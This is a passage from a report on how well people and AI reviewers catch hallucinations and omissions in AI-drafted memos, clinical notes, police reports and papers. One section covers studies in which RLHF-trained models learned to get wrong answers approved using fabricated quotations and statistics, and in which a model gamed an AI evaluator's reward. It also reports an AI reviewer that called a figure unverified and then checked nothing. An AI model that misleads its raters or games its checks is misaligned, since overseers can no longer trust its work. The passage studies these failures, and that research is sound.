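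Experts also notice large errors more readily than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of them deliberately wrong. They detected 29% of ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. More skilled experts don't always find more errors. In *Don't overthink it*, a study of errors in business process diagrams, high-performing experts found errors no more often than weaker ones, though they did better on diagrams without errors. When experts got a diagram wrong, they were more likely than novices to report correctly used symbols as misused.

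Line (d) raises a further difficulty because it is about how inspectors behave, which is just outside the engineer's field. An engineer who has seen a dozen inspectors accept open windows may conclude that the sentence is obviously true. But an engineer probably designed those workshops, and inspectors also visit many that nobody designed with ventilation in mind. The official might take the engineer's "yes, that's right" as expert confirmation when it is closer to a personal impression. It would be better to ask the engineer how they know. If the answer is experience on a few projects, the official should ask an inspector or keep the narrower sentence from the code of practice.

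### Does training on human approval favour errors that people miss?

The comparisons so far have varied the reviewers and kept the errors the same, but training may also change the errors. Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Truth affects the score only as far as the raters can recognise it, so an error that raters miss does not lower the score.

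Suppose, for example, that a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, ten obvious and ten subtle, and that people catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. A reviewer would find 12 of the 20 errors, or 60%. Now suppose that training removes errors in proportion to how often raters catch them. One obvious error and seven subtle ones remain, and the same reviewer would find an average of three of these eight, or 37.5%. The detection rate has dropped although the reviewer is as good as before. The training still helps, because the reviewer now misses five errors instead of eight.

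The more serious worry is that training makes wrong answers more persuasive without making them rarer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 35 experienced readers judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, and ten students judge model-written programs. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the share of wrong answers that the readers approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs that the students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

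The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. In one case it invented quotations full of statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The students tested programs by running a few simple examples. One program written after training passed every test the evaluators devised but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

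A later examination of the code casts doubt on much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training software had cut the passages so short that in roughly 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. So the language model couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model could reward only arguments that sounded good. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation, but their paper had not mentioned these limits.

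The critics then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, using the full passages and a newer model. They report on ICLR Blogposts that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and that the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text mattered. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task. They accept the general argument that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

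Given their criticism, the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how much RLHF misleads people in general. But the flawed set-up is quite similar to the common situation where a rater reads a confident claim with no source, such as line (d). In both cases, the rater has to judge the argument without the facts behind it.

Other experiments found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but on one of the tests it also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric and weasel words. This can also happen when the evaluator is an AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained long enough on an AI evaluator's approval learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising.

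The researchers prevented the collapse by giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the questions, as little as 1% in one run. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. Developers can do this for mathematics and programming, where they can establish the right answer. For a claim about what inspectors usually accept, they would first have to collect the inspection records that the official couldn't find.

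## Invented events and missing facts, which need independent investigation

Line (e) of the ventilation memo describes a site inspection that never took place. Line (f) marks an omission, where the memo should have covered a rule on stored solvents. The official could start checking the earlier lines by looking up a citation or asking an engineer about a claim. But line (e) cites nothing, and nobody can work out from knowledge of ventilation whether somebody visited a particular workshop on a particular day. The official has no sentence to check for line (f) because the memo never mentions the rule.

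An invented event is a hallucination, because the draft presents as fact something that did not happen. An omission is not strictly a hallucination, because it presents nothing as fact. But if the memo ended with "No other rules apply to this workshop", the missing rule would make that sentence false, and therefore a hallucination. Even if every statement in a memo were true, a workshop owner who followed it could still break the law or start a fire because of what it left out, so a reviewer has to look for omissions as well as hallucinations.

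### Checking an inspection that never took place

Suppose line (e) reads "An inspection on 12 March found the extract fan in working order". The easiest check is to ask the colleague who ran the AI tool what information they gave it. If they supplied only the room's dimensions and the fan's data sheet, the tool probably had no basis for the sentence.

That makes the inspection doubtful but doesn't prove that nobody went. The official can ask the workshop manager and the inspection team, and look for a travel claim or an entry in a visitors' book. As with a failed search for a regulation, a missing entry is weak evidence if people often forget to sign the book. If the manager remembers no visit and the team has no record of one, the official should remove the sentence.

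Going to the workshop would only show whether the fan works today. The official may need to know that too, since a reader of the memo could rely on it. Nothing about the sentence looks suspicious, so the official has to ask for evidence of every event in a draft, including the ones that sound routine.

### Examinations recorded for telephone calls

Similar inventions occur in clinical notes drafted by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the note for the clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 American clinic encounters and 40 scenarios written by the researchers.

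An AI model searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two AI models from different developers then compared each of these with the full transcript and tried to refute it. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. On one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the scribe's note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The scribes had presented what patients said as clinicians' observations. The details might be accurate, but a reader would believe that a clinician had seen the rash. The audit counted 42 findings of this kind, from ten consultations.

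Scribes invented other events too. One clinician still had to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the note listed it as done in the clinic that day. Another clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded advice about those risks as given in the current consultation. In a third case, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied.

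The 31.3% rate depends heavily on how strict the checking was. When the researchers gave the same reviewing model a more lenient standard for confirming errors, the share of possible errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. In a sample of the notes, between 28% and 97% had at least one failure, depending on the standard, so the published rate is near the strict end of that range. The scribes also had no patient records, which might have prevented them from inventing identities and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8%.

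A doctor on the research team checked a sample of 21 findings and upheld 20. An independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The researchers had also mixed in 13 errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and both clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. The AI reviewers may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error someone points out to them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

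### Who could catch an invented examination?

The clinician who took the call is best placed to catch the error, because they know they examined nobody. But they still have to read the examination section, and they may read past the description of the rash because it is familiar. How soon they read it also matters. A clinician will probably remember for some time that a consultation was by telephone, but after a full day of appointments they could easily forget whether one patient had reported swollen knees. One scribe recorded that a patient denied swelling, when the patient had reported inflamed knees and the clinician had found them swollen.

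A colleague who was not on the call would first need to know that the appointment was a call. If the appointment system shows this, the contradiction is obvious even without medical knowledge. Otherwise the colleague needs the recording or transcript, and the task becomes an ordinary support check. The recording and transcript may not be kept for long, however. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, reports that products differ in how long they keep both, and says automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of what happened.

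Someone reading the note a year later has the least evidence to check it against. An ECG normally leaves a recording in the patient's file, so a reader who looked for it might notice it was missing, but a physical examination often leaves no record except the note. The reader could ask the patient but would have no reason to, and might compare a new rash with one that no clinician ever saw.

### A football match that was never played

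An invented event also reached a public body in Britain. On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group for large events recommended that Aston Villa give no tickets to Maccabi Tel Aviv fans for a match on 6 November. After public criticism, the group's chair asked West Midlands Police for a written report on the risks. The police report, for a meeting on 24 October, stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

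No such match took place, as the chief inspector of constabulary confirmed in a letter to the home secretary (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee told the inspectors that the claim about the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford later admitted in a letter to MPs that the claim came from Copilot, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision*, and he stepped down. His earlier denials suggest that people who approve a document may not know that any of it came from an AI tool.

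Sky Sports reported that the hallucination had helped police justify the ban, but the timing makes this less clear. The group had made its recommendation eight days before the meeting for which police wrote the report. However, the chair intended to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so a false statement in it could have affected whether the ban stood. Cooke also thinks the report's inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

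Unlike the inspection in line (e), a professional football match has a public record. Anyone could have looked up West Ham's fixtures and seen that the club played Olympiacos that evening, in a different competition. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received, including false information from AI. An invented event needs independent investigation only if the reviewer has no access to a record that would show whether it happened.

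Other errors in the police report took more work to expose. It stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river at an earlier match in Amsterdam. The official Dutch reports, which the force had reviewed, described someone throwing a Maccabi fan into a canal. Rereading those reports would have caught this error. The police also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been on duty. The force's own records of a briefing by Dutch commanders gave a figure of about 2,000. The commanders told the inspectors that the figure was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

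The inspectors collected about 200 documents and held 20 interviews, but could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said in their video meeting with the force. Nobody had recorded the meeting, the accounts differed, and the West Midlands officer who attended had thrown away his handwritten notes. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot.

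### Notes with facts missing

Omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings in the scribe audit (23.1%). In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the advice for it without the diagnosis. A reader would find no false sentence in either note. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

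Earlier audits found that omissions accounted for between 54% and 86% of errors. The lower share here may be due to the strict checking, in which the AI reviewers upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A missing fact is easier to defend than an invented one because a good note has to leave out some of the conversation. The reviewer must notice that a fact is missing and also decide whether it matters.

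The number of errors is also a poor measure of their harm. O'Kane and colleagues cite hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. If nobody corrected them, 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about 0.6% of sentences in each case, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because one is a share of note sentences and the other a share of transcript sentences.

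The same review reports that, in direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to add unnecessary or invented detail. It also cites a finding that nurses did not record 50.5% of the patient problems they discussed. A clinician who replaces an AI note with their own may therefore remove some invented details but omit more information.

### Does finding missing law mean redoing the research?

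Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that reviewing an AI-drafted legal document can't reveal missing authority "even in principle". A reviewer can find an invented case or a misstated ruling by comparing everything in the draft with the legal record, but a binding decision that the draft omits isn't there to compare. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know which decisions belong in the draft, which takes the research that the AI tool was supposed to do.

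Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, cites a judge's observation that AI-generated filings often ignore binding decisions of the state's own appeals courts. A model rule that New York judges can adopt requires people who file AI-assisted documents to review them carefully and ensure they contain no fabricated material. A brief with only genuine citations could meet the requirement on fabricated material and still omit the decision that defeats its argument.

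The argument is convincing if the reviewer has to guarantee that nothing is missing, but less so if the reviewer only has to find a particular gap, because reviewers can often learn part of what should be there from other sources. A lawyer who practises in the field knows its leading cases and may notice at once that one is absent. Judges cite earlier decisions, so someone who opens a cited case to check that it supports the draft may find the missing one mentioned there. The other side's brief may also name it. These methods take far less work than redoing the research, but they can't show that the draft is complete.

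Williams contrasts legal drafting with document review, in which lawyers use software to sort a fixed collection of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones. Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents the software missed by sampling its rejects. If it rejects 100,000 documents and a random sample of 1,000 rejects contains five relevant ones, it has probably missed about 500. They can't estimate a draft's omissions this way, because nobody has gathered all the authorities that it could have cited.

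### Looking for missing facts with a transcript

A transcript makes omissions easier to check because it contains everything said in the consultation. A reviewer can list the important facts in it and look for each one in the note. To test how well AI judges find missing facts, Fox and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

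The judge rated both notes against the transcript, and the researchers calculated

score = (pairs in which the flawed note rated lower + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

so a judge that guessed would score 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, scores ran from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. One version rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same rating in 63%, which makes 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585. In most pairs, then, the missing fact made no difference to its rating.

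In ordinary use, a judge sees one note, with no clean copy to compare it with. The best of the scored versions flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Listing the facts first helped considerably. One AI model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another then marked each fact as present in the note or absent from it. This method scored 0.79 on pairs the researchers had kept aside, where the best ordinary judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Giving an ordinary judge the list and asking for one overall rating produced only about a third of the gain. The rest came from judging each fact separately. A list had about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changes an overall impression of the note.

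Even so, the methods missed most omissions. A rule that flagged a note when any critical fact was absent caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. When a single prompt told the model to list the facts and then check them, and the model had more time to reason, it caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Neither method worked well when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The rule caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind.

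However, the listing method scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, because a note can include every listed fact and still contain an invented sentence. A reviewer therefore needs to compare each statement in the note with the transcript and each important fact in the transcript with the note.

Most of these results come from one family of models, run with little or no reasoning. A Gemini model did better on omissions, scoring 0.55 and 0.68 with two versions of the judge, but it still scored higher on added or altered content, at over 0.95. On real scribe notes, the rule about critical facts flagged 22.4% of notes in which the audit had found no errors, though some of those flags may have been real omissions that the strict audit had not counted.

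### How people compare

Fox and colleagues collected figures on human reviewers from other studies, but did not test reviewers on the benchmark. In one study, clinicians with the source document at hand found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could notice from the text alone. Their detection rates averaged 61.8% and ranged from 42% to 92%. Fox and colleagues consider this easier than finding a missing fact in a note that still reads well.

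These studies used different texts and errors, so we can't tell from them whether people do better than the AI judges. In an experiment with patient messages, physicians missed omissions and factual errors about equally often, so people may not share the judges' particular weakness. But the 50.4% is discouraging, because having the source at hand is about the best condition a reviewer can hope for. A clinician who checks a note against its transcript might still miss half of what the scribe left out.

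### Seven deletions that no AI reviewer noticed

Scientific papers have no transcript, but they have conventions about what authors should report. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. One deletion removed the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best AI system tested, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

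In one of those seven cases, Litvak deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (filing a plan before the study) and about having reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Without these statements, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many measures and published only those that gave the desired result.

A reviewer with a standard reporting checklist could have noticed that the statements were missing, but the checklist would not show whether the researchers had left out any measures. To find out, the reviewer would need the original plan, the full data or an honest answer from the researchers.

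The test doesn't give a detection rate for omissions, because Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions. It also doesn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the errors but made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. An AI model did most of the matching of comments to planted errors, with only some checks by hand, so small differences between systems mean little.

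### Finding the solvents rule

The official has no transcript for line (f) but can list what a ventilation memo should cover, preferably before reading the draft. A list made afterwards would probably follow the memo's headings and have the same gaps. The list might start with what people do in the workshop, what they store there and what gives off dust, fumes or vapour. The official can then look for each item in the memo.

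If the colleague's instructions to the AI tool mentioned solvents, comparing them with the memo would expose the omission. Otherwise, the official would have to ask the workshop owner what is in the room. Once the official knows about the solvents, the rule is fairly easy to find. For flammable solvents, a search of British safety law should lead to the Dangerous Substances and Explosive Atmospheres Regulations 2002, whose precautions include ventilation to stop an explosive mixture of vapour and air from forming. The subject therefore clearly belongs in the memo.

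The list depends on accurate answers. If the owner forgets about some drums in a back store, the official could complete every item and still approve a memo that omits the rule. A real inspection, unlike the invented one in line (e), would probably have found the drums.

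## How often reviewers catch errors in practice, and what changes the rate

A suitable reviewer could find most of the errors described so far. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues measured how many such errors doctors actually find in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and could edit each reply before "sending" it in the simulation.

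Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors planted in four of the 18 drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, a detection rate of 25% to 35% per error. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Five caught the ketoacidosis error, so an error that could have killed a child was no easier to notice than the others. A primary care physician is qualified to catch all four. The typo needed only careful reading, and anyone can look up vaccination guidance.

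Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each draft and still left the error in. A record that someone edited a draft is therefore poor evidence that they checked it. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

This was a small simulation, and in practice clinicians often don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly found low use in live trials, where clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. If clinicians discard most drafts, fewer errors will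 reach patients, but clinicians can discard a draft without noticing its errors. Reviewing also takes time, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how errors and unnecessary details add to the editing.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A detection rate of one third could mean that the physicians couldn't tell flawed drafts from sound ones, or that they had doubts but were reluctant to change a message that looked acceptable. Signal detection theory, introduced earlier, separates these explanations.

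Signal detection theory assumes that each statement arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who flags every statement that arouses more than a threshold amount. False statements arouse more suspicion on average, but the levels overlap because some true statements sound odd and some false ones sound ordinary. The measure d′, calculated as z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), is the distance between the average suspicion for false statements and the average for true ones, in standard deviations.

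Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct statements. After a warning that AI tools make mistakes, the same reviewer catches 60% and wrongly flags 19%. The two values are

before: d′ = −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12

after: d′ = 0.25 − (−0.88) = 1.13

The warning doubles the detection rate but doesn't make the reviewer better at telling true statements from false ones. It only lowers the threshold for how suspicious a statement must seem before the reviewer flags it, from 1.64 standard deviations above the average true statement to 0.88. In a draft with 100 statements, five of them false, the reviewer would catch an average of 1.5 errors before the warning and three after it, while false alarms would rise from about five to 18. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if each flag takes a minute to check and a missed error could lose a court case, but not if each flag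 takes a specialist a day to check.

Some warnings may do better than this. In the 2024 experiment on plausible answers described earlier, a warning raised detection without significantly changing how people rated genuine answers. Researchers can tell a better reviewer from a more suspicious one only if they measure false alarms as well as catches, and they seldom do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and lists sensitivity and response bias as the outcomes for only one of them.

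### How often people open the sources

Even an alert reviewer has to open a source to check whether it supports a claim. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, and recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

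The students knew they were supposed to judge accuracy, though nobody had told them to use the references. Their satisfaction scores were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because there were only 12 students and the systems were from July 2025. Professionals have more reason to check, but clicks overstate how much people check, since someone can open a page without reading it.

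Surveys of workers have had similar results. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In another, by EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. In the survey mentioned earlier, 91.6% of university students endorsed verification in principle, which is easier than doing it.

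### What researchers do when they check AI answers

*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) reports a study of how 16 academic researchers checked AI answers in their own work. Each spent 30 minutes thinking aloud while doing a task for which they had already planned to use an AI tool. They did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

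Nine of the 16 said they didn't trust language models, but distrust did not always lead to checking. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary named the model GPT-4 when the paper used GPT-4V, and decided that this "kind of doesn't matter". That may have been a reasonable judgement about a side issue. Six participants also postponed checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. This avoids checking material they never use, but someone who returns to their notes months later may not remember which claims they checked.

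The researchers usually began checking when something clashed with what they knew, or when a summary didn't sound like the paper's author. Those who asked for summaries of papers they knew checked selected points, while those who asked about unfamiliar papers often accepted the summary as it was, even though they were more likely to be misled.

Some of the participants' checks also failed. One participant asked an AI tool for sources three times and received fabricated references in academic style. Others searched a paper for a phrase from the AI's answer and couldn't find it, because the AI had reworded the passage. One participant trusted the tool's label and rejected a paper it had wrongly described as a systematic review.

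A successful check could make people less careful too. One researcher looked up a quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, accepted it as correct, and didn't check the next two quotations. The quotation was a misquotation by the standard courts apply to legal filings, because it joined two sentences without saying so.

### Automation bias in experiments on AI advice

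Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on research in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to limited attention: people with several demands on their attention give less of it to a machine that usually works, and are especially likely to skip independent checks.

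In a field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. A third group, who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Lijo (2026), who sets out these results in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that they can't show whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much or had little at stake in the experiment.

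AI advice often helps overall. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), one randomised trial found no significant improvement in doctors' diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4, but later trials found gains in patient management and diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 also took longer in the management trial. But average performance can improve even when some doctors abandon correct answers for wrong ones. In another randomised study that *AI Consilium* cites, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

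In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

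The 23 harmful changes depended heavily on whether any source seemed to support the AI's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no source seemed to support the AI's, but in only eight of 23 (34.8%) when at least one did.

The researchers required these physicians to assess every source, which is more than most reviewers do. The physicians also had good reason to believe answers that seemed supported. On the questions that three physicians had rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The physicians erred when a source appeared to support a false answer. However, Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, so some physicians may have seen support in a source because they already found the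 answer convincing.

Two studies of pathology AI tools that are not language models report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%.

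These percentages are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so they can't be compared directly with the two thirds of errors that the primary care physicians missed. In the lung trial, the AI was wrong only 120 times, so harm followed about 10% of its errors. That is still encouraging. A pathologist looks at the same slide as the AI and can form an independent opinion, whereas the official reading the ventilation memo has no independent view of the site inspection in line (e).

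### Time pressure and rare errors

Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, however, the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The analysis was only descriptive because the sample was small, so it doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure on the rate.

Reviewers who have to find an error, rather than respond to a single recommendation, may suffer more from a lack of time. Lijo treats this as a search, in which the chance of finding an error that is present within V minutes is

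s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 33% of errors in two minutes, 63% in five and 95% in 15.

Reviewers spend longer on a draft when they expect more errors. In Lijo's example, an error takes ten minutes to fix during review and causes 600 minutes of lost time if it gets through. A reviewer who thinks that 30% of drafts contain an error should spend about 18 minutes on each, and one who thinks that 3% do should spend about six. If the true figure is 30%, the first reviewer lets an error through in 0.85% of drafts and the second in 8.5%, but the second looks more efficient if only the time spent is recorded.

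The expected number of errors can also move the threshold for raising a flag. In signal detection theory, the threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p) / (k × p)) / d′

where t is measured in standard deviations above the average true statement, p is the share of statements that are false, and k is the number of false alarms that one missed error is worth. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 who considers a missed error as bad as ten false alarms. If 5% of statements are false, the best threshold catches 49% of them and wrongly flags 13% of the true ones. If 1% are false, it catches only 6% and wrongly flags 0.4%.

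The detection rate can fall as a tool improves, even if the reviewer's attention never slips. In practice, attention probably does slip. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their experiment may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. A good drafting tool may make errors far less often, so physicians who use one every day could miss an even larger share of them.

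In October 2026 Lijo published an experiment on how the expected error rate affects review, using an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up the true values one line at a time. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer had the correct error rate, no wrong figure got through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure.

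The AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that showed it was wrong, so the errors got through because it did not look. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The test covered only one model, and Lijo had written the costs into its instructions, so we can't infer from the results how much less a person would check. But they do show that organisations using AI to check AI drafts should be careful about what they tell the checker.

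### Showing the AI's uncertainty

A tool could show reviewers who can't check everything where it is least certain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people in the United States who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight difficult medical questions using AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could open links or search the web before deciding.

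One group saw no measure of uncertainty. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one.

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants without highlighting rejected 48.3% of wrong answers and 17.3% of right ones. With highlighting, they rejected 42.7% and 11.4%. Their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones (d′) was about 0.9 without highlighting and 1.0 with it, too small a difference to mean much in this experiment. Highlighting mainly made people less ready to object, although a warning is meant to do the opposite. They may have assumed that words without highlighting were safe.

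Showing participants scores for reasoning steps reduced checking. They opened fewer links and searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without a display. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let participants judge reliability without consulting other sources. This is a problem when the scores are inaccurate, and language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

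The AI answers came from GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and better uncertainty estimates might help more. The questions were also hard to settle by searching. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right.

### Warnings and trust in the supplier

General warnings are the easiest measure to implement, but Blanchard and colleagues find that their effects are the weakest and most mixed. In one study they review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail seems more promising, and in another study it helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Specific warnings can still fail, as the one about mathematics did in the Boston University experiment.

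Blanchard and colleagues also find that sources and visible inconsistencies tend to make people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations alone can make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete. Chanda and colleagues' results indicate that a source helps only if the reviewer can tell what it supports.

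Many people receive AI tools from an employer, hospital or public body, whose name may affect how much they trust the output. Blanchard and colleagues consider this plausible but understudied, and found little direct evidence from organisations' own tools. For example, if the official's department had approved the tool that drafted the ventilation memo, the official might check the memo less carefully because of that, even though the approval may only mean that the tool keeps data secure. A department could reduce this confusion by telling staff what it tested and which kinds of error it found.

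### Checklists, automated checks and planted errors

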